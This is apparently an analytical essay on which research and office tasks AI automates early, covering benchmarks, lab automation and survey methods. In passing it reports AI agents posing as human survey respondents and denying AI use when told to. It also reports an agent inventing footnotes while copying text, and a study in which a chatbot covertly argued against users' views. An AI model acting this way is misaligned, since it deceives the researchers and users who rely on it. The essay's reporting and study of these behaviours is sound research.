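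GDPval is also easier than a real job. The prompt contains the full context, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people, and tasks that involve personal data or proprietary software. Parity on GDPval is good evidence that AI can do well-specified office tasks, but it doesn't show that AI can do the jobs those tasks came from.

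### Why digital tasks fail

Missing context causes some of the failures. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context for the same GDPval tasks, the results got worse. Ho thought Claude's article suffered because the model had too little information about his writing preferences. But missing context can't explain most failures on the Remote Labor Index, where the agent receives all the necessary files, and it doesn't explain the mistake in the pilot experiment.

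AI also fails at some of this work because it has trouble with graphical software. The clearest example is Ho's task of moving a finished article, which takes a person about two hours and requires almost no taste or specialist knowledge. Claude, working in a web browser, couldn't copy the whole text from Google Docs. It copied one block at a time and, on a second attempt, started reading the article from screenshots. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

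A program could have found the error immediately by comparing the footnotes with the originals. The task had digital inputs, nearly complete context and a result that was mostly easy to check, but AI still failed it. Neither digital inputs nor automatic checking is therefore sufficient for AI to succeed at a task.

This weakness is shrinking quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Some errors can be fixed by having a model check its own output. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check the layout. The share of agents that did so rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared. However, 64% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting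 errors, down from 86%.

Other AI work falls short on qualities that only a person can judge. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model's graphic had too much information to read easily, while a human designer made a simple chart. On the Remote Labor Index, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless. Both models had the examples or specifications they needed, but no test could have detected the clutter or the careless prongs.

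People also disagree about this kind of quality. The experts who graded GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. A company training a model on such work has to use noisy scores, even when experts provide them.

Agents sometimes succeed at work that can't be checked automatically, though. The few Remote Labor Index projects that the first agents completed included logos, advertisements, sound effects and written reports. No program can check whether a client will like a logo, but an agent can make one with an image generator in a single step, without having to keep a plan, a 3D model and several pictures consistent with each other.

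| | Redesigning a bathroom | Moving an article to two websites | Running a pilot experiment | Making a basic chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Yes: plan, photos and measurements | Yes: a finished document | Yes: a question and models to test | Yes: data |
| Digital output | Yes: drawings, 3D model and pictures | Yes: two web pages | Yes: results and a write-up | Yes: an image |
| Automatic checking | Little: dimensions, but not appearance | Largely: a program can compare the texts | Partly: a program can count empty answers but not interpret them | Partly: the numbers, but not the clarity |
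| Accessible context | Complete, by design | Nearly complete | About what a new employee has | About what a new employee has |
| New data gathering | None: somebody had already measured the room | None | None beyond running the models | None |
| How far AI does it in late 2026 | Best attempt in July was not acceptable; newer models complete many more projects | Failed in February; AI now operates software better | Runs it, but may misread the results | Usually acceptable on the first try |

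### Whether rising scores rescue the prediction

A defender of the prediction can reply that these failures are temporary. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has doubled about every three months since October 2025. Hinchcliffe warns against projecting this trend, since the score can double only once more before it reaches 100%, but even much slower progress would soon take it past 50%. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer.

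Progress on rubric items could also make automation increase suddenly. In the ten-item example, raising *p* from 0.65 to 0.95 increases the chance of a fully acceptable result from about 1% to 60%. Epoch AI's staff would then have a strong reason to delegate a task they previously had little reason to delegate. In February, Ho gave each of his three tasks a 5–10% chance of automation by the end of 2026, and expected even odds for all of them by early 2029.

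This reply drops the claim that digital inputs are sufficient for early automation and keeps the weaker claim that they make it more likely. Commissioned digital work could be automated later than routine coding but still well before interviews or laboratory work.

The scores are compatible with that order but can't confirm it. The Remote Labor Index excluded physical labour and contact with clients, GDPval excluded manual work and communication between people, and Mollick's definition also leaves out the physical world and other people. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would support the prediction only if AI's success at work with materials and people had risen more slowly or started lower. None of these tests measured AI's success at that kind of work.

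## Laboratory experiments

Laboratory work includes handling materials, which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index left out. If the need to gather physical data delays automation, AI should take over the file-based parts of a laboratory project before the bench work.

### One biology project in six steps

A Google project allows this comparison within a single study. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a particular protein. One target was thrombin, a blood-clotting protein for which researchers already had aptamers. The other was myoglobin, a muscle protein with no natural groove for DNA to bind to. The agents designed roughly 1,000 candidates in each of three rounds.

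**Reading.** The agents searched the literature and found DNA motifs that bind thrombin. The literature on myoglobin was less useful. The researchers tested four published aptamers, and none bound under the conditions in this laboratory.

None of the 167 new thrombin designs worked in the first round. The fixed ends that the laboratory needs to copy and read each strand had stuck to the designed part. In the next round, the agents modelled whole strands, and 26.0% of the new designs worked. In the last round, 42.1% worked.

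A company synthesized the strands. The researchers mixed them with protein-coated magnetic beads, washed away whatever didn't stick, and copied the rest.

**Measurement.** A sequencing machine read the copies, and software counted how often each design appeared.

**Analysis.** The success rate for myoglobin fell from 10.2% to 3.7% in the second round. An agent worked out why from the counts, without human help. Most of the strands that bound myoglobin also bound other proteins, and 97% of these unselective strands had the same kind of fold. The agents switched most of the next batch to other folds, and the success rate rose to 33.5%.

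**Writing.** Agents wrote up their findings for the next round, but the researchers recalculated the published results with their own statistical procedure.

| | Reading | Design | Bench work | Measurement | Analysis | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Yes: papers | Yes: earlier results | No: DNA, beads, protein | No: DNA | Yes: counts | Yes: results |
| Digital output | Yes: notes | Yes: sequences | No: strands that stuck | Yes: counts | Yes: a diagnosis | Yes: a paper |
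| Automatic checking | Little | Partly: folding, but not binding | Partly: control strands expose some faults | Largely | Partly: the next round tests it | Little |
| Accessible context | Mostly | Mostly | Partly: handling details may go unrecorded | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| New data gathering | None | None | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| How far AI does it in late 2026 | Most of it | All candidates in this project | People did it here | A machine does it, without AI | Most of it between rounds | Drafts; people answer for the result |

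AI did the steps that work from files and people did the bench work, as the prediction implies. The rising success rates are weaker evidence of the agents' skill, because a different AI system designed the first round and no simpler program received the same data for comparison. The strongest binders were also modified versions of published motifs, while the entirely new designs that the researchers tested one at a time bound thrombin much more weakly.

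Measurement doesn't fit the pattern, since it starts from a physical sample, yet a machine does nearly all of it. People did the bench work, but this doesn't show that robots couldn't have done it. Cutts and colleagues think that robots could run their whole procedure, which has only three bench steps and takes about ten days. They chose aptamers partly for this reason. Testing a designed protein takes seven steps and three to six weeks.

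### Digital inputs that people first had to measure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape is an entirely digital task, because the input is a string of letters and the output is a list of atomic coordinates. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

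AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Researchers had determined these structures by physical measurement, most often with X-ray crystallography. For that method, they made each protein in cells, purified it, crystallized it, fired X-rays at the crystals and calculated the positions of the atoms from the way the X-rays scattered. One structure could take months or years. AlphaFold also compared each protein with related sequences from other species, which also came from physical samples.

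Even the scoring depended on laboratory work. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and a program scores the predictions against those measurements.

Protein structure prediction would have counted as a task with digital inputs in 1971, because a protein's sequence could be written as text. AI took almost fifty more years to do it well. Part of the delay was due to limited methods and compute, since the Protein Data Bank had passed 100,000 structures by 2014, several years before AlphaFold 2. But a model could not have learned much from the seven structures the archive held in 1971. The need for data from physical experiments can therefore delay the automation of a digital task as well as a physical one.

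The aptamer project shows what can happen when such an archive is missing. Cutts and colleagues tested whether nine existing software tools could pick out the myoglobin binders among 1,441 strands from the last round. They measured success on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Boltz-2, which predicts how a protein and a strand of DNA fit together, scored 0.499. The best score was 0.763, from a program that calculates how cleanly the DNA folds and takes no account of the protein.

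The researchers link the poor scores to the scarcity of measured aptamer structures. The comparison with AlphaFold isn't exact, because predicting binding differs from predicting shape and licence terms excluded some tools, but the inputs were just as digital.

A large archive doesn't remove the need for experiments either. When researchers design new proteins to bind a target, 60% to more than 80% of the designs that software ranks highest typically fail in the laboratory, according to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026).

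### Physical work that machines took over early

In the late 1970s, researchers sequenced DNA by running fragments through a gel and reading the bands off a film by eye. By the late 1980s, they could buy machines that detected fluorescent labels and sent the sequence to a computer. The Human Genome Project relied on such machines and finished in 2003, long before any language model could write a usable analysis script. Liquid-handling robots, which move measured volumes between the wells of a plastic plate, also became common in drug discovery before language models existed.

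These machines, like automated weather stations, are not AI, but they took over work with materials long before AI could do much of the related reading and writing.

The robot scientist Adam is a closer counterexample because it also chose what to test. Musslick and colleagues describe how Adam investigated yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. It used logic to propose candidate genes, chose experiments to test them, ran the experiments with robots and used the results to choose the next ones. Its builders reported its discoveries in 2009. However, people had given Adam a model of yeast metabolism and purpose-built equipment, and it could not have switched to a different kind of biology.

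### The long tail of bench work

Sequencing and liquid handling are both physical procedures that laboratories repeat many times in the same way. In February 2026, the genomics researcher Andrew Carroll argued that this repetition determines which procedures are automated first. He expects laboratories to automate large-scale procedures one at a time. There are many other procedures that each laboratory rarely repeats, and he expects most of these to be automated only when robots can do skilled work in general, such as plumbing or electrical repairs.

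Carroll gives an example from his first year as a doctoral student, when he wanted to watch plant cells rebuild their walls. Coconut water helps them do this, but harsh processing destroys whatever makes it work, so he cycled to a shop, bought a fresh coconut, cracked it open in the laboratory and filtered the water. He says that if a machine had done all his gene cloning, he would have spent more time at the microscope.

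A simple calculation shows why repetition matters. Suppose it costs *F* to set up a robot for a procedure, and each run then costs *r* instead of the *h* it costs by hand. The robot pays for itself after

*F* / (*h* − *r*)

runs. If the set-up costs $50,000 and each run saves $50, that is 1,000 runs. A researcher who needs the procedure twice will do it by hand, even if a robot could manage it perfectly well.

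Set-up takes a lot of work because somebody has to write the robot's program, measure the exact positions of plates and containers, and adjust the settings for each liquid. It can easily go wrong even with coloured water, as Delley and colleagues found when they asked an AI agent to dilute dyes by half eleven times in a row. For most dyes, the measured concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step. At 1.45 per step, the last well would be about 60 times weaker than the first instead of 2,048 times.

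The agent suspected poor mixing. A person then watched the video and saw that the pipette tips were at the bottom of the wells, where the dense dye collected, and that some tips were pressed against the plastic. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing through the full depth of the liquid nearly fixed the problem.

Standardization and scale predict the history of bench work better than digital form does, but they don't replace it as an explanation:

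| | Standard and often repeated | Rare or done once |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Counting DNA sequences: software has done it for years | Writing an analysis script: AI often does it |
| Physical | Sequencing and liquid handling: automated before language models | Preparing fresh coconut water: still done by hand |

In the left-hand column, machines took over both kinds of work. Digital form matters in the right-hand column, because a language model can attempt a new script with little more than a prompt. *F* is then close to zero, so AI is worth using even for a single run. Mathematics is the extreme case, since a theorem needs to be proved only once. On this account, digital inputs matter most for work done too rarely to justify building a machine.

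### Laboratories directed by AI

The best-documented recent example is the kind of standardized work where Carroll would expect automation to succeed. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of making protein in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. The test protein glows green, so a machine could measure how much each recipe produced.

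Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each. Software rejected invalid designs, robots mixed and incubated the rest, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes. The best produced protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

Ginkgo's staff still wrote all the robot protocols and prepared and loaded the reagents. They also changed several stock solutions, some of which formed solids or were hard for the robots to dispense accurately. Partway through, they improved the cell extract and the DNA. At the same stage, GPT-5 gained internet access and a copy of the paper describing the previous record, so nobody can say how much of the large improvement that followed was due to the model.

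The $422 result also came from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same recipe yielded about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture.

This task is physical, but a program can score it, so it helps separate the effect of digital inputs from the effect of automatic checking. GPT-5's success suggests that a good automatic score can make up for the lack of digital inputs, at least when robots can run the test. But the mixtures usually had to incubate for 20 hours, and each test used up reagents. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical tests, which are slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources.

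Robots can also produce measurements faster than people can work out what they mean. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix and bake powders overnight while AI chooses the next experiments. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes how a jammed rack or spilled sample triggers an alert to a student, who tries to fix the problem remotely. In 2023 the lab reported making dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed.

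The most direct challenge to Carroll came in November 2026, when Bai, Zhao and colleagues published *Self-Building Labs*. They used GPT-6 Astra to prepare laboratories for procedures the labs weren't set up to run. The model built a simulation of the equipment from photographs and manuals, planned the robot's movements in the simulation, and refined them on the real robot using cameras and force sensors. Once a movement worked reliably, the system saved it as an ordinary program that could run without the model.

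In one experiment, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. It sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot to fill a plate, then had a robot arm seal the plate and load it into a machine that measured the glow for eight hours. In another laboratory, it found that a stirring device had no holder for vials, so it designed one, printed it and had a robot install it.

The quantum-dot experiment nearly refutes the strictest version of the prediction, that AI automates a task early only if its inputs are digital. The task started with bottles of chemicals and produced new physical data. But people had prepared the solutions and approved the plan, and a single successful plate doesn't show that the system is as reliable as a technician.

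If such systems work more widely, they will lower the set-up cost *F*, and much of the long tail could be automated sooner than Carroll expects. Bai and colleagues haven't yet measured how much engineering time their system saves. Their laboratories already had robots and instruments that software could control, and they demonstrated transport between workstations and floors only in simulation. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether a step had worked.

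### How much faster the whole project gets

Slow laboratory steps limit a project in the same way that waiting for compute limits AI research. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the project's time *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. If the project used to take 1 unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

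1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies it to a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. With *p* = 0.05 and *s* = 100, the new time is 0.95 + 0.0005 = 0.9505 of the original. The project gets about 5% faster, so a three-year project would finish less than two months early even though AI had automated those tasks completely. With *p* = 0.5, the new time is 0.505 and the project gets 1.98 times faster, close to the limit of 2 for an infinitely fast AI.

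The result therefore depends mostly on *p*, and estimates of *p* vary widely. For *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues asked eight senior researchers about projects they had led. The projects took 72 months on average, with 73% of that time spent on tasks other than running experiments. Doing those tasks 100 times faster would cut the average project to about 20 months, a 3.6-fold speed-up.

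That is probably too optimistic, because the 73% includes ethics approval and publication, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people. But 5% is too low for what AI can now do, since it leaves out experimental design, data analysis and writing. The researchers doubted the 100-fold figure for some tasks, and all seven who rated it for experimental design called it too high.

Some bench time can't be shortened by better robots either, because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Hebenstreit and colleagues work through a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of experiments, 3 of which are biological waiting. If AI makes the thinking and writing 100 times faster and robots make the other 9 months of experiments 25 times faster, the project takes

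24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

This is ten times faster than before, and waiting now takes up 83% of the time. If thinking and writing are the only parts that speed up, the project still takes 12.2 months.

The formula assumes that AI leaves the list of experiments unchanged, which may be its biggest weakness. A better design can make an experiment unnecessary, as when a biologist uses a predicted protein structure instead of spending a year growing crystals. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) allow for this in *AI in Science* by treating scientific productivity as the product of four factors, one each for generating questions, ideas and designs, and one for testing them. In a model like this, doubling the share of designs that work doubles the number of successes from the same number of tests, even if each test takes just as long.

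They also cite an estimate by the economist Chad Jones that is closer to Amdahl's law. Jones calculates that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the US economy, would raise output by only 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same answer when *p* is 1/3 and *s* is infinite.

Laboratories can also speed up the slow steps directly. Blekhman describes Capable, a startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. To save time elsewhere, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

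## Surveys, interviews and experiments with people

Interviewers and survey researchers also gather new data, but they seldom need a robot because most of what they collect is words, which people can type or speak into a computer. AI should automate this work late if gathering new data delays automation in itself, but could automate it early if the obstacle in laboratories was mainly handling materials.

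To study people, researchers generally write questions, recruit participants, gain their trust and consent, ask the questions, code the answers (sort them into categories) and interpret the results. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) say that researchers now widely use AI to transcribe, translate and code answers, and increasingly to draft and edit questionnaires. They describe using AI to collect data as still relatively uncommon, and AI systems that run a whole survey as extremely rare.

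That order fits the prediction, but it reflects how much researchers use AI for each task. AI can already do more of the work of asking people questions than its rare use for this suggests.

### An AI interviewer at work

A survey can show how strongly people oppose immigration without showing why. Three people might choose the same point on a scale, one because she can't find a flat, another even though he speaks warmly of immigrant colleagues, and a third because his family has always thought so. An interviewer can learn about these differences by asking follow-up questions, but has time to talk to only a limited number of people.

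Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, used AI to conduct such interviews about migration policy in Germany. They wrote the interview guide and told the AI to stay neutral and ask follow-up questions without steering respondents. Respondents either typed to OpenAI's GPT-4o or spoke to one of its voice models. The researchers randomly assigned 1,039 people to text, voice or a choice between them, and analysed 571. They lost about a quarter of the records because respondents had to manually enter an ID number to link the interview to their questionnaire. Other people gave up partway, especially those assigned to voice. At about ten minutes each, the 571 interviews total roughly 95 hours.

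Before the study, team members played difficult respondents who talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the interview, and used the results to improve the instructions. They also tried the newer GPT-5, but it asked so many follow-up questions that interviews became far too long, so they kept GPT-4o. During the study, respondents could flag anything offensive or inappropriate, and fewer than 1% did. On average, respondents rated the interviewer above the midpoint for politeness, clarity and impartiality. Many still said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time, particularly those who had typed their answers.

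These checks show that people found the AI interviewer acceptable, but they don't show that it got as much information as a good human interviewer would have. Direct comparisons are few and small. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned 41 people to an AI or a human interviewer in a chat window. In the pilot study reported in *AInterviewer* (2026), answers to trained human interviewers scored slightly higher for specificity (3.8 against 3.5 on a five-point scale), a difference that could be due to chance. The AI collected more text overall, because it took less time to write each question. Wuttke and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI performed about as well as student interviewers but got less rich answers than experts did.

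Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, supplied German respondents more slowly than planned, so the team had to add a second panel. A better language model wouldn't have helped, because the team was short of respondents.

Getting consent also took little AI. Participants read about the study, learned that they would be talking to a language model, and agreed to take part before it began. Software can show a form and store the reply, but the researchers remained responsible. They offered anyone who flagged a problem direct contact with the lead investigator. Rothschild and colleagues argue that AI adds to these duties, since researchers must also account for what an AI system may infer about people and how others may reuse the data.

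Distrust of AI interviewers seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports the reactions of 66 people after an AI interview. Asked to compare AI and human interviewers, 28 chose the midpoint, 25 leaned towards the human and 13 towards the AI. Some felt less judged than they might have with a person, while others found the experience strange or distrusted it. But the figures leave out anyone who would have refused an AI interview.

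To code the German transcripts, AI divided them into 16,034 segments and labelled each by topic and type of argument. Trained researchers then checked the labels against a codebook. The researchers interpreted the results themselves. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, had fairly similar scores on the immigration scale, but 19% of the SPD supporters' segments were about social cohesion, compared with only 9% of the FDP supporters'. Wuttke and colleagues think such gaps reveal different mental models of migration. The gaps might also reflect the phrases each party's politicians use, and no program can settle which explanation is right.

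| | Writing questions | Recruiting | Trust and consent | Asking | Coding answers | Interpreting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Yes: earlier surveys and papers | Partly: lists of possible participants | No: it depends on the person | No: the answers don't exist yet | Yes: transcripts | Yes: coded answers |
| Digital output | Yes: a questionnaire | No: people willing to take part | Partly: a form, but not the trust | Yes: a transcript | Yes: labels | Yes: a paper |
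| Automatic checking | Little | Partly: a program can count sign-ups, but may miss fake ones | Little | Partly: whether each topic came up, but not how honest the answers were | Partly: agreement with human coders | Little |
| Accessible context | Mostly | Partly | Partly: people may not explain their doubts | Partly: text leaves out tone and surroundings | Mostly | Partly |
| New data gathering | Only for pretests | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | None |
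| How far AI does it in late 2026 | Drafts and edits; people review | People and ordinary software do it | Software shows the form; researchers stay responsible | Whole interviews in some studies | Much of it; people check | Helps; people decide |

### Conversations as an experiment's treatment

Some experiments measure the effect of the conversation itself. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, a website paired them with an AI or a human persuader, and they rated the policy again afterwards. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a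 conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

AI also let the researchers run comparisons that they couldn't have run with people alone. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't make debaters write that much that fast, but they could slow the AI down and shorten its messages to match. Under those limits, the AI was no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching, which suggests that its lead came from the amount of information it could deliver.

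The length of the research still depended on people. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, up to ten months after their conversations, to find out whether the effects had lasted. AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The wait is even clearer in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment on whether a chatbot could quietly change opinions in everyday use. The experiment needed daily users, so the researchers built their own chatbot, emailed registered voters in three US states, and paid those who joined to use it for four weeks before the experiment started. Over those four weeks, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

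The researchers then assigned 3,160 people to different groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, which was rare. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen such an argument, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the site, but 40% still never saw one. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation.

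The AI handled 92,308 sessions in that group alone, far more than a research team could have managed by hand. But enrolment opened on 22 June and the final survey closed on 1 October, and a faster chatbot would not have changed those dates.

### Language models in place of respondents

Researchers may be tempted to replace human respondents with language models if people are slow to find and slow to answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the usual method to a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. The researcher gives a language model the profile of a real survey respondent, with details such as age, race, education and party, and has it answer as that person. Repeating this for thousands of profiles produces a "silicon sample", which the researcher can tally like a survey. Argyle and colleagues reproduced broad patterns in US political surveys this way.

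Success on an old survey can be misleading, because the results may have been in the model's training data. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, avoided this problem by registering their predictions before the survey. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using that person's profile and answers to 258 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. Afterwards, 1,161 real residents answered the same questions.

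The researchers used rank correlations to check whether the simulation ordered the questions correctly, for example from highest to lowest average answer. For comparison, they measured how well the order in one random half of the real respondents predicted the order in the other half.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation against half the respondents | One half of the respondents against the other |
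|---|---:|---:|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The simulation was nearly as good as people at identifying which questions would divide the city from the county. It was poor at identifying which questions people would disagree about most, and its answers varied too little (an average variance of 0.06, against 0.10 for people). Its failure to predict political differences is weaker evidence against it, because conservatives and liberals barely differed on these mostly local questions. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by late 2026. Extra training on an earlier year of the survey improved the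 ranking of questions by how much answers varied.

Simulated survey answers can be badly wrong for particular groups. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares people's and models' answers to seven questions about PCs. Among people aged 60 and over with at most a primary education, 86.3% gave the lowest answer to every question. None of the simulated people in this group did, and their total scores averaged 14.63, compared with 7.48 for the real people.

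The polling firm Verasight has an interest in showing that real respondents are valuable, but its results are similar. In its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, simulated samples came within about 4 percentage points of Donald Trump's overall approval rating, but were off by more than 10 points on average within subgroups and did badly on new questions. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found the same weakness with subgroups. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the prompt.

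A simulated experiment can produce an effect that people don't show. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had models rate how winning or losing various sums would feel. Eight of nine chat models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas people had rated them about equally on the same task. In the two models tested further, most of the difference disappeared when all the sums appeared in one prompt. The study measured the models' own ratings, not their predictions about people, but it shows the risk of treating a model as an ordinary participant.

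### What a record cannot contain

One of the new Baltimore questions was whether residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours. The simulation predicted that 64% would say yes, but only 37.5% did. With more than a thousand respondents, chance can't explain a gap that large.

The model could draw on the 2025 answers and on whatever its training data contained about Baltimore, its climate and its housing, but none of this recorded what anyone had done the day before. If wildfire smoke had reached the city that week, residents would have kept their windows shut, and the simulated answers would have stayed the same. A researcher could add weather and air-quality reports to the prompt, which might well improve the estimate. But even if the model had estimated exactly 37.5%, the researcher would have needed a survey to know it was right.

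An AI interviewer can ask the resident instead of guessing the answer. Either method would give a spreadsheet column of yeses and noes from an AI system, but only the interviewer's column would contain new information about Baltimore.

Simulated respondents therefore replace some data gathering with inferences from data that people have already supplied, rather than automating the gathering itself, much as AlphaFold can save a biologist from growing crystals. Bafna and colleagues recommend using simulated respondents to decide which draft questions to include in a survey of real people, which makes the simulations a tool for writing questions.

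Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at the Pew Research Center, says in the center's *Q&A* on threats to polling that polls exist to give the public a voice, so the people giving the answers have to be real. Making AI-generated answers more accurate would not resolve this objection.

### AI answers in surveys meant for people

AI can reach people through online surveys, but it can also pose as a human respondent. In 2025, Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that could complete surveys by itself. In the abstract, reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he warns that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

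Using AI agents to cheat on paid surveys has become cheap. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents each take a survey 40 times. The survey had paid its human participants £0.75. One agent cost about four US cents per attempt, and three ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of the electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people because they differed the most.

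Estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. AI agents made up 1% or less of respondents on every platform except Amazon's MTurk, where 11–16% failed the study's test, and most of those looked like older kinds of bot. The lead author works for Prolific, which sells access to participants, and the study used Prolific's own detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that detector correctly classified all 249 surveys in a trial.

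*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Subtracting that 2.4% leaves roughly 4% to 39%. The upper figure may still overstate the share of AI agents, because people at home who rush or ask a chatbot for help could fail the same tests.

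*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys that weren't meant for them. This offers limited protection, because when Rilla and colleagues told their agents to pose as humans, only one of the nine regularly admitted to using AI. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think Westwood overstates the danger by treating separate risks as one. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the low rates measured on most platforms give their view some support.

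Screening out suspicious respondents can make a survey less accurate. Mercer (2026) tested three screening methods in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, and one, matching respondents to voter records, increased error because it removed genuine people.

Recruiting people offline avoids much of the problem. The Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel by posting letters to randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can volunteer or open a second account. Panel members take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so a cheat could earn around $22 a month. On a site that anyone can join, five fake accounts each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day would earn $30,000 a month. Recruiting by letter does make Pew's surveys slower and more expensive, though.

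Kimble (2024), in *Is Online Research Losing Its Edge?*, argues that AI makes in-person research more valuable. Kimble runs a behavioural research centre at Duke University and so has a stake, but the argument is sound. Researchers who meet participants know that they are people, and that certainty becomes more valuable as AI gets better at imitating people online.

### Access to people or digital records

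Digital records explain AI's progress in drafting questionnaires and coding transcripts, but not in asking interview questions, because the answers don't exist when an interview begins. The persuasion experiments are an even clearer exception, and a strong counterexample to the claim that early automation requires digital inputs. The AI had to respond to a person it knew almost nothing about, yet it did better than experts, and nobody repeated its conversations.

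If each message counted as a digital input as soon as the participant sent it, a reading from a laboratory instrument would count too, and the prediction would no longer distinguish work on existing files from gathering new data.

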